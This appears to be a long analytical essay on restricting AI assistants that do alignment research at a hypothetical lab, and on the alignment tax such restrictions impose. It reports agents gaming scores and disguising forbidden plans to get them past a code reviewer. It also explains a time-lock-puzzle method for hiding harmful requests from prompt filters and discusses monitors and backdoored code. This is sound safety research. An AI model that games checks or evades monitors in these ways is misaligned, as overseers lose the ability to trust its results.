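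The filtering research itself relied on a model with knowledge of the subject. To get examples of dangerous documents for comparing their classifiers, Chen and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions about weapons. A thoroughly filtered assistant could not have supplied those answers from memory. It might have been able to write the questions for *Deep Ignorance*, since each question came from an abstract that the assistant could read.

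The team also needs to test the full model. If Larkmoor's rule covered every copy the team could use, the team would be testing a filtered model while customers used an unfiltered one, and it could learn nothing about the product on sale from a low score. Larkmoor would have to exempt the model under test, and probably the assistants that judge its answers.

A filtered assistant would probably lose little ability on projects unrelated to viruses, as long as its filter preserved general knowledge and reasoning as well as the filters in these experiments did.

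### Studying misaligned behaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out research papers on how AIs might deceive people, sabotage work, scheme or cheat their reward systems. They hope that a model trained without these papers would be less able and less inclined to behave in misaligned ways. But the filter would also remove the subject that an alignment team studies. An assistant that had learned nothing about scheming would struggle to design a test for it or to recognise it in a record of a model's actions. It might also be more likely to reveal to a model that it is being tested, because the warning that models can notice tests appears in the same literature.

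Such a filter seems feasible. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* described early work to measure how much popular training sets discuss AI control and evaluation methods, with the aim of training models without that material. Researchers have since pretrained models without texts on how an AI might subvert its overseers and how people might stop it. The models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. A developer might welcome that result in a customer-service assistant, but it would seriously handicap an assistant meant to help find holes in the developer's defences.

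A developer might still accept that handicap if texts about misaligned AI made models behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only what the training data contained about AI. They gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned action and one misaligned action. The misaligned action might, for example, help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. An alignment assistant with access to the next model's training could face a similar choice.

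One model learned from ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with texts that portrayed other intelligent machines and non-human beings negatively. This removed about 9% of all documents. Two more models learned from ordinary data plus artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's artificial documents and well in the other's. These documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

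| Training data | Questions covered by the added documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing texts about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. This matters for the alignment team because adding examples leaves the existing research in the training data. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it, so the model learns about misalignment while it learns to avoid it. O'Brien, who worked on the study, called the improvement from filtering modest and said the researchers did not make filtering a central recommendation. Adding good examples slightly lowered the average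 score on seven general benchmarks, from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.48 for the filtered model.

The results became harder to interpret after all four models received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra examples of misaligned AIs now also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, filtering could make a model look better after pretraining but remove data that would have made post-training more effective.

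The experiment also doesn't show that safety research in particular does harm, because the filter removed discussion of AI ranging from science fiction to technical papers on scheming. The models were small, and their choices between two written options are a poor guide to what an assistant would do over weeks of work with access to real systems.

Filtering may work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* notes that models trained without toxic text do not reliably become safer, and are sometimes easier to attack after safety training. The paper suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so there may be no small set of documents to remove.

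Even if a filter on texts about AI did improve behaviour, Larkmoor would have little reason to apply it only to the alignment team's copies. The capabilities team's copies should be well behaved too, and that team would lose less from the filter because it does not study misalignment.

A narrower filter is easier to defend. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. O'Brien raises a similar worry about detailed reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Future models will learn from those reports unless developers filter them out, and he considers it unclear how much that would help a misaligned one. Larkmoor could keep such material out of every copy's training data and put it in the prompt only when a researcher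 needs help with it. An assistant that reads about a monitoring system in its prompt would probably understand it less well than one trained on the whole literature, but most of the alignment team would lose nothing.

### Writing training code

Filtering out information about weapons should do little harm to an assistant that writes code to train and test models. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in how well their filtered model predicted code, although predicting the next piece of a program is easier than writing a whole program that runs an experiment correctly.

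Larkmoor might worry more about the coding ability itself, because a copy would need it to tamper with the next model. The GRAM experiments offer a partial precedent for removing it. One compartment held Lisp, a programming language rare in ordinary training data, as a stand-in for specialised or private code. Roland and colleagues could delete it and leave the model's knowledge of common languages largely intact. Larkmoor could similarly keep its assistants from learning the internal code that trains its products. But alignment researchers sometimes need that code. The best method from Anthropic's nine copies of Opus 4.6 brought no significant improvement in Anthropic's production training system. A team whose assistants could not work with such a system would find it harder to discover or fix failures like that.

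Removing the general ability to write training code would be much harder. A program that trains a model to be less sycophantic shares most of its parts with one that trains a model to be better at mathematics. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

Hacking raises a similar problem. In the GRAM experiments, the cybersecurity compartment learned from academic papers, while the rest of the network learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the compartment made the model worse at predicting text from those papers. A model that programs well but never saw the papers might still be good at breaking into computers, since much of hacking consists of understanding ordinary code well enough to find its mistakes. To find out, Larkmoor would have to train a large filtered model and test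 it on both programming and hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

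## Non-agentic models as alignment research assistants

Larkmoor could also restrict its alignment team's copies by taking away their ability to act. The copies would answer questions but never carry out a plan, so they could not tamper with the next model themselves. But Anthropic's automated researchers got their results by repeatedly running code and training models, which these copies could not do. How much the team would lose depends on how much of its research consists of answering questions.

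### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed design for a non-agentic assistant, called Scientist AI, as an alternative to the agents that AI companies are building. Lead author Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI.

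Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.

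The argument for Scientist AI is that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world to escape human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. An ordinary chatbot without tools would still have the goals that, on this account, post-training typically gives a model, and it could still influence the people who read its answers.

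Scientist AI has two parts. One is a world model, which takes in observations and produces theories about what caused them, each with a probability. It follows Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first term on the right is the theory's probability before the system sees the data. It halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so it is higher for simpler theories. The second term measures how well the theory predicts the data.

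The other part is an inference machine, which answers questions. It works out what each theory implies and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose Larkmoor's new model has answered honestly in every test. The world model gives a 70% probability to the theory that Larkmoor's model is honest, and 30% to the theory that it recognises tests and behaves well during them. If the first theory implies a 95% chance of an honest answer to a customer and the second implies 40%, the inference machine reports the overall chance of an honest answer as 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 79%. A chatbot trained to please might tell the researcher that the model is honest.

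Bengio and colleagues include several features meant to keep the system from developing goals. Training rewards the system for fitting a fixed set of data, never for its effects on the world. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. It treats a sentence in its data only as evidence that someone wrote it, since the writer might have been mistaken or lying. A researcher can also ask it to assume that its answer will have no influence, which guards against self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of failure that might lead managers to cancel a project. Finally, a theory that contained a hidden agenda would take longer to write down, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable before the system sees any data.

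These arguments apply most strongly to an ideal system. A real one would use a neural network to approximate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but they accept that no search is guaranteed to find every good theory. If the search misses the true explanation of a model's behaviour, the system will give too much probability to the others.

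Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up science, blocking other AIs' actions that would probably do harm, and helping people work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence, and how. The last is closest to what Larkmoor's alignment team does. They worry that an untrusted agent given this work could propose code with a back door that people can't detect. A system with no goals would have no reason to do this, so if the design worked, it would reduce the danger of an assistant deliberately sabotaging safety research.

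In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that the most advanced models were showing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution.

LawZero has since published a formal safety case for Scientist AI. It addresses "implicit agency", LawZero's term for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not be visible in a system's answers. LawZero argues, roughly, that a predictor would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way to do harm by deception. Such patterns are rare in an untrained network, and training doesn't directly reward them. The guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor, and they don't prevent anyone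 from building it into an agent.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero does not appear to have published any test of a working Scientist AI as a research assistant. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies' models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

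### One study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at Larkmoor wants to know why a model is sycophantic, often agreeing when a user states a false belief. Training may have taught the model to agree with users even when it has the information to correct them. Or the model may be uncertain about the answer and treat the user's opinion as evidence.

A non-agentic assistant can do most of the work of forming hypotheses. It can read the transcripts and papers the researcher supplies, suggest explanations and estimate how probable each is. For example, it might give two explanations even odds.

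The non-agentic model can also help choose an experiment. Bengio and colleagues would train a separate part of the system to propose experiments whose results are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Testing the model under study on hard questions would reveal little, since both explanations predict that it will give in to the user. Questions that it always answers correctly when no user states an opinion would be more informative. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model will usually give in on these questions if it wants to please, and a 20% chance if it is only unsure. If it does give in, the probability that it wants to please rises from 50% to about 82%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 11%.

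The researcher now needs a program to run the experiment. The assistant could write one as a single answer, but could not run it, read the error message and fix the mistake. The researcher would have to run the program and paste each error into a new question. The researcher or an ordinary script would also have to start the training runs and restart any that fail. A script that trains the same model three times and saves the scores makes no choices, so it does not turn the assistant into an agent.

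Once the results are in, the assistant can update its probabilities and point out other explanations for the scores. Because the assistant remembers nothing, the researcher must give it the records of earlier runs each time. It can predict what another experiment would show, but the researcher decides whether the answer is worth having. The assistant can also draft the write-up and give a probability for each claim. The researcher decides what to claim and takes responsibility for it.

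So the assistant contributes most before and after the experiment, and people have to do most of the work in between. This slows the study more when that work takes up more of the total time.

The researcher may be tempted to automate this with a short script that asks the assistant which change to the training is most likely to lower the sycophancy score, makes the change, records the result and asks again. Each answer would still be only a prediction, but the script would add a goal, a memory and the ability to act to the assistant's intelligence, and together they would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could create an agent this way by accident, and they propose having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger.

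Making the assistant forget everything between questions is weak protection against this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents made steady progress even though each one started a new session after every attempt and relied on a file to know what it had already tried.

Replacing the script with a person helps only if the person sometimes rejects the model's suggestions. A researcher who carries out every suggestion without understanding it is just a slower script. Either way, the most effective way to lower a sycophancy score might be to train the model on the test itself. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking even Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, including that it finds loopholes like this one.

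Bengio has since extended the design, and he believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, Larkmoor could automate the whole study fairly safely, but it would be using a safer agent, and the alignment team would no longer have to give up the ability to act.

### What agents already do

Agents can already handle the middle of a study. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. The experiments on ten alignment failures give a better idea of what a team would lose without agents, because they compare agents with human researchers.

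For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model, sharing results and building on one another's code. Each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and the agents continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. A separate program scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks without showing the agents the test questions.

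The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

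For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the researchers tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, the gains largely carried over. For seven of the failures, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven.

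The comparison lets only the agents revise their ideas, and it favours them in two other ways. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better than these 28.

However, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea on the four failures where a human idea passed the ability checks and scored above zero. At a pace of 150 methods in 48 hours, that is about 27 attempts. So the agents' first ideas were probably no better than the humans', and much of their advantage seems to have come from testing many ideas and building on what worked. A non-agentic assistant would lose that part of the advantage. Human direction did not make up for it, since 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

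Replacing agents with people would also be expensive. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid their human participants $150 an hour.

The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. This is some evidence that monitoring can work, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

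The researchers also tested a case closer to Larkmoor's, in which a current model helps align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

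All these problems came with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems without one. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, largely from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS.

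They rejected both, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

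The agents failed mainly in judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for something less interesting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued that no method of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

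Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found a suitable real-world dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days and repeated most of the other mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They have released the reviews, and the logs for the project whose paper is now public, so others can check their interpretation.

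Together, the two studies suggest that banning agents would deprive an alignment team of the help that current AIs are best at giving. The agents were good at engineering and repeated testing, which people would have to do themselves if their assistant were non-agentic. People would have to oversee decisions about what counts as good evidence anyway, since the agents were poor at making them.

Scientist AI might weigh evidence better than the agents, which abandoned a theory after a small, weak experiment. A system that keeps considering several theories should not do that. Reviewing also consists of answering questions, and the AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a good one. An AI reviewer may also miss the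 same mistakes as the people who trained it, the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### Using Scientist AI to guard an agent

Larkmoor might try to get the benefits of both by letting an agent run the experiments while Scientist AI checks each action. Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails of this kind. A near-term version would adapt an existing language model, and a later one would use a Scientist AI trained from scratch.

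In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on what such guards can do. They consider an untrusted language model with an external filter that can test the model's behaviour in advance but has no access to its internal workings. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts and run much faster than the model.

The proof relies on a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but can't be opened without a set amount of computation. Suppose opening one takes a minute, and the filter has a second to check each prompt. An attacker puts a request for bomb-making instructions inside a puzzle, then writes an ordinary prompt, using the puzzle's digits to choose between equally suitable words. The prompt looks harmless, so the filter lets it through. The model recovers the digits from the wording,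 opens the puzzle and answers the hidden request. If time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

Another theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. For any language model, there is a second model, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues also show that letting a filter rewrite prompts, instead of only rejecting them, does not always solve the problem.

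Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI, concluding that a Scientist AI that screens prompts for a more powerful agent can't reliably block every harmful one. Bengio and colleagues already say that a guard must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Ball and colleagues reply that, if so, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all. One possible answer is that Larkmoor would want both because the agent can act and the guard can't.

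The theorems show that some models would defeat any such filter, but they don't show that a typical model would. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, though they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The results also don't rule out guards that examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. Larkmoor's alignment team could inspect the agent this way because Larkmoor has its own model's weights.

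None of this counts against using Scientist AI to explain why a model is sycophantic, because the theorems concern a filter that has to block harmful text, while the researcher only wants a good explanation. The theorems are relevant to screening experiments, though. Bengio and colleagues want one Scientist AI to propose experiments and another to screen them for danger. Ball and colleagues object that even a stronger screener could miss some dangerous proposals. They add that the second system seems unnecessary if the first is as trustworthy as its designers hope.

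Ball and colleagues also suggest that their theorem on answers indirectly implies a need for agency, because taking an action may sometimes be the only way to learn how harmful it is. Alignment researchers often face a similar problem, since they may have to train a model to find out what a training method does to it. But a person can run that experiment, so it doesn't follow that the assistant has to be an agent.

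## How large the alignment tax is when only safety copies are restricted

An alignment team whose assistants can't run experiments has to do more of the work itself, so it gets less done. That loss is an alignment tax, and how large it looks depends on the comparison. Losing half of its output would be a disaster for the alignment team, but would barely affect the finances of a company where that team is small.

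### Three ways to measure the tax

One proposed measure of the alignment tax is a ratio of two lengths of time. The top number is how long humanity would take to build an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human abilities) if nobody built one until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe. The bottom number is how long humanity will take to build an AGI as things stand. A ratio of 1 means safety adds no time. The measure's proposer guessed that the leading developers expected a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.5, and that many pessimistic researchers took ratios of 2 or higher seriously.

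The ratio measures only calendar time. Suppose Larkmoor is the world's only developer, and its capabilities work will take four years while the safety research running alongside will take five. The ratio is then 5/4, or 1.25. If a safety-only restriction doubles the time the safety research takes, the ratio rises to 2.5. But if the safety research would have taken only two years, doubling it leaves the ratio at 1, because Larkmoor still finishes both in four years. So the restriction raises the ratio only if the slowed safety research finishes after the capabilities work.

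Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) instead defines the safety tax as the total investment in safety needed to avert the danger from a technology at a given level of capability, divided by the total investment in capabilities. Both are measured in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months. The tax can change as the technology improves. Error-correcting codes permanently solved the problem of noisy signals, so the tax for that problem becomes trivial as the technology grows. Computer security needs continual investment because each advance gives attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to fall between these extremes, with a tax that rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

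Suppose Larkmoor needs to spend a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities, and restricting its assistants halves what each dollar of safety spending achieves. The tax then doubles from 10% to 20%. If Larkmoor keeps spending 10%, it has to accept more risk. Cotton-Barratt draws curves that each show the spending needed to keep risk at a certain level. A company that gets less safety from the same spending moves to a curve with higher risk. The restriction would therefore show up in his measure even if it caused no delay.

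In Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt and Stastny define a "deference-goodness tax" as the effort needed to keep AIs trustworthy and wise enough to take over the safety work, relative to the effort needed to make them that capable in the first place. In both cases, the effort is mainly computing power for running AIs and experiments. The tax could be negligible, or it could be far above 100% if trustworthiness took ten times as much effort as capability. They also express it as lead time, for example a three-month head start on dangers from outside the company.

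Greenblatt and Stastny's measure is for a later stage, when AIs run the research themselves, but some of the reasoning already applies to Larkmoor. They point out that if AIs have poor research judgement, or if several must check each piece of work, the AIs are in effect slower. A restriction that makes an assistant less useful would raise the tax in the same way. They also expect extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help work on trustworthiness more than it helps capabilities work. If so, weakening the alignment team's assistants would do more harm than weakening the capabilities team's assistants to the same degree.

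None of these measures separates Larkmoor's research from its sales, and that separation is the main difference between a safety-only restriction and an across-the-board one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, is more useful here because it separates lost performance, the expense of alignment work, and delay before a model's release. A safety-only restriction doesn't change the product's performance, but it lowers the performance of the assistants that do the alignment work, which makes that work more expensive, slower, or both.

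### How much the alignment team slows down

A worked example with invented numbers shows how the loss arises. An assistant takes over a share p of the work on a project and does it s times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If people alone would need a year, the work left to them takes 1 − p years and the assistant's part takes p/s years. The speed of the research, compared with people working alone, is:

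speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel processing. Even if the assistant were infinitely fast, the speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − p). The anonymous blog post *The 20x Ceiling* gives the example of a task that can never go more than 20 times as fast because 5% of it cannot be sped up.

Suppose an unrestricted assistant does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people. A year's research then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so the team works 3.57 times as fast as it would without an assistant. A restricted assistant is just as fast but can do only 50% of the work, perhaps because it can't run its own experiments. The same research then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, so the team works only 1.82 times as fast as it would without an assistant. The restriction therefore reduces the team's output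 by 49%.

Taking away three-eighths of the assistant's tasks halves the team's output, because each task that goes back to people takes ten times as long as before. People become the bottleneck, so a faster assistant helps little. Even an infinitely fast assistant that did half the work would make the team only twice as fast as it would be with no assistant, far below 3.57 times.

The share of the work that an assistant speeds up matters even more when it helps only with reading and ideas. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. Making those steps a hundred times as fast would shorten the whole project by less than 5%.

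*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a more general model than Amdahl's law. Research consists of many tasks, and one parameter sets how much a slow task holds up the rest. Amdahl's law is the extreme case with the strongest bottlenecks, where being very good at one task can't make up for being slow at another. In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can, so s now stands for how much more the assistant achieves per dollar than a person.

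With weaker bottlenecks, Larkmoor's team works faster both with and without the restriction, because it can partly make up for its slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones. But in this example, the restricted team still works at between 47% and 51% of the unrestricted speed for every strength of bottleneck that Jones's model allows, so the halving doesn't depend on Amdahl's strict assumption.

Jones also calculates that a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% times their share of the research budget. With the strongest bottlenecks, that share is about 9% for Larkmoor's restricted team, because most of the money pays people to do the tasks the assistant can't. Making the assistant 10% faster would therefore speed up the research by less than 1%. Larkmoor would gain far more by giving the assistant back some of the tasks it lost.

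### What the whole company loses

This example assumes that safety work is 5% of Larkmoor's research, capabilities work is the other 95%, and both teams rely equally on their assistants. An across-the-board restriction slows all research to 51% of its former speed, so Larkmoor loses 49% of its research output. A safety-only restriction loses it 49% of 5%, or about 2.5%. The company's loss is then one-twentieth as large, but the alignment team still loses 49% of its own output.

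Restricting every copy would also cost Larkmoor sales, because its customers' copies would be worse. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and more people adopted them, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. A safety-only restriction avoids this problem because the customers' copies don't change.

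The table shows how the losses change with the size of the safety effort and the share of the work that a restricted assistant can do. The unrestricted assistant always does 80% of the work, and both assistants work ten times as fast as people.

| Work the restricted assistant can do | Alignment team's loss | Company's loss if safety is 1% of research | Company's loss if safety is 5% | Company's loss if safety is 20% |
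|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 6% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 24% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 49% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 66% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 13% |
| None | 72% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 14% |

The top row might describe a model that lacks knowledge of virology and serves a team that seldom needs it. A ban on running code would belong much further down. The tax therefore isn't the same for all restricted safety copies. The tax from a filter that removes 2% of the work is about an eighth of the tax from a restriction that removes 30%.

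The loss also depends on how useful the assistant was before it was restricted. If a restriction reduced the share of the work it could do from 60% to 50%, the team's output would fall by 16%. If the share fell from 95% to 50%, output would fall by 74%.

Restrictions reduce the alignment team's output by the same percentage whatever the team's size, but the company's total research output falls less when safety is a smaller share of it. If safety is 1% of research, restricting the alignment team alone reduces total output by a hundredth as much as restricting everyone would. If safety is 20%, the reduction is a fifth as large.

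Real companies' safety efforts may well be small. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. Olson's rough count was 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of four companies, or about 3.4%. Those employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research, so safety's share of research staff would be higher.

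Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, counted publications instead, using a language model to sort the titles of 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Commenters objected that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Developers do publish much of their safety work, so the count probably overstates safety's share of research. It also missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment blog. Safety's true share of research isn't public.

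Nobody has good figures for p and s either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear whether AI raises productivity as much on safety teams as on others. They recommend that companies survey their staff about this and test AIs separately on safety and capabilities research. Randomised trials could compare people and AIs more rigorously, but would take much more effort. Larkmoor could replace the invented figures in the table with results from this kind of work, though staff sometimes misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

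The closest published precedent for this accounting is Leike's case in which AIs do the alignment research for each new generation of models. If the computing power for that research costs 1% as much as developing the new model, a 1,000% performance tax raises the research cost to only 11% of the development cost. Leike concludes that a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable, because an alignment assistant doesn't have to compete for customers.

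Leike assumes that the developer spends more to get the same amount of research, whereas the Larkmoor example assumes a fixed budget that buys less research. His calculation applies only if the developer is willing to pay more and extra computing power can make up for the restriction. A model that gives worse answers may match a better one if it gets several tries. But more tries can't make up for a ban on running code, and a model with no knowledge of virology may be wrong every time. Leike adds that his calculation works only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's. Otherwise the taxes compound across generations.

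### What the average leaves out

The 2.5% is an average, and almost all of its weight falls on research that the restriction doesn't affect. If Larkmoor took AI assistants away from its alignment team altogether, the team would work at 28% of its former speed, but the company would lose only 3.6% of its research output (bottom row of the table). A manager who watched only the company's total could easily think a restriction was mild when it was ruinous for alignment research.

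The alignment tax is often given as an average like this. Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computing power an aligned model needs to do as well as an unaligned one. In one example, the aligned model must produce four answers and keep the best one, but only on the 10% of tasks that are difficult. He puts the tax at 40%, though a commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrected this to 30%, since only three of the answers are extra. For someone who uses the model only for those tasks, the tax is 300%. The tax can also vary without this extra step. Young notes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) that how much ability a model loses in alignment training depends on the task.

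The average treats a lost month of safety research as equal to a lost month of capabilities research, but gains in capabilities research can't make up for losses in safety research. Larkmoor relies on safety research to find out whether the results of its capabilities research are safe to release, and a better training method can't replace a missing safety assessment.

That dependence also casts doubt on the claim that the restriction does not reduce sales. Suppose the alignment team needs ten weeks to assess a new model with unrestricted assistants. At 51% of the speed, it needs almost twenty. If Larkmoor waits for the assessment, the whole company loses nearly ten weeks of sales of the new model. If it releases the model after ten weeks, it loses no sales but has only about half the evidence it would have had with unrestricted assistants. So the figure of 2.5% with no lost sales holds only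 if Larkmoor is willing to release models that its alignment team has not finished checking.

Leike counts such a wait as a tax in itself. OpenAI's alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months, and by 2022 the company could do the same for a new model in about three by reusing much of the data and code. He expected that saving to be temporary, since more capable models would need new methods. He also thought delay would matter more than lost performance for automated alignment research. By that standard, a restriction that doubles the time the research takes is a heavy tax even if it costs the company little money.

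### Whether a smaller tax is easier to pay

A defender of the safety-only restriction might answer that a small tax a company accepts does more good than a large one it refuses. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it. Larkmoor's managers might accept a 2.5% loss of research output, but they would never accept a 49% loss along with lost sales.

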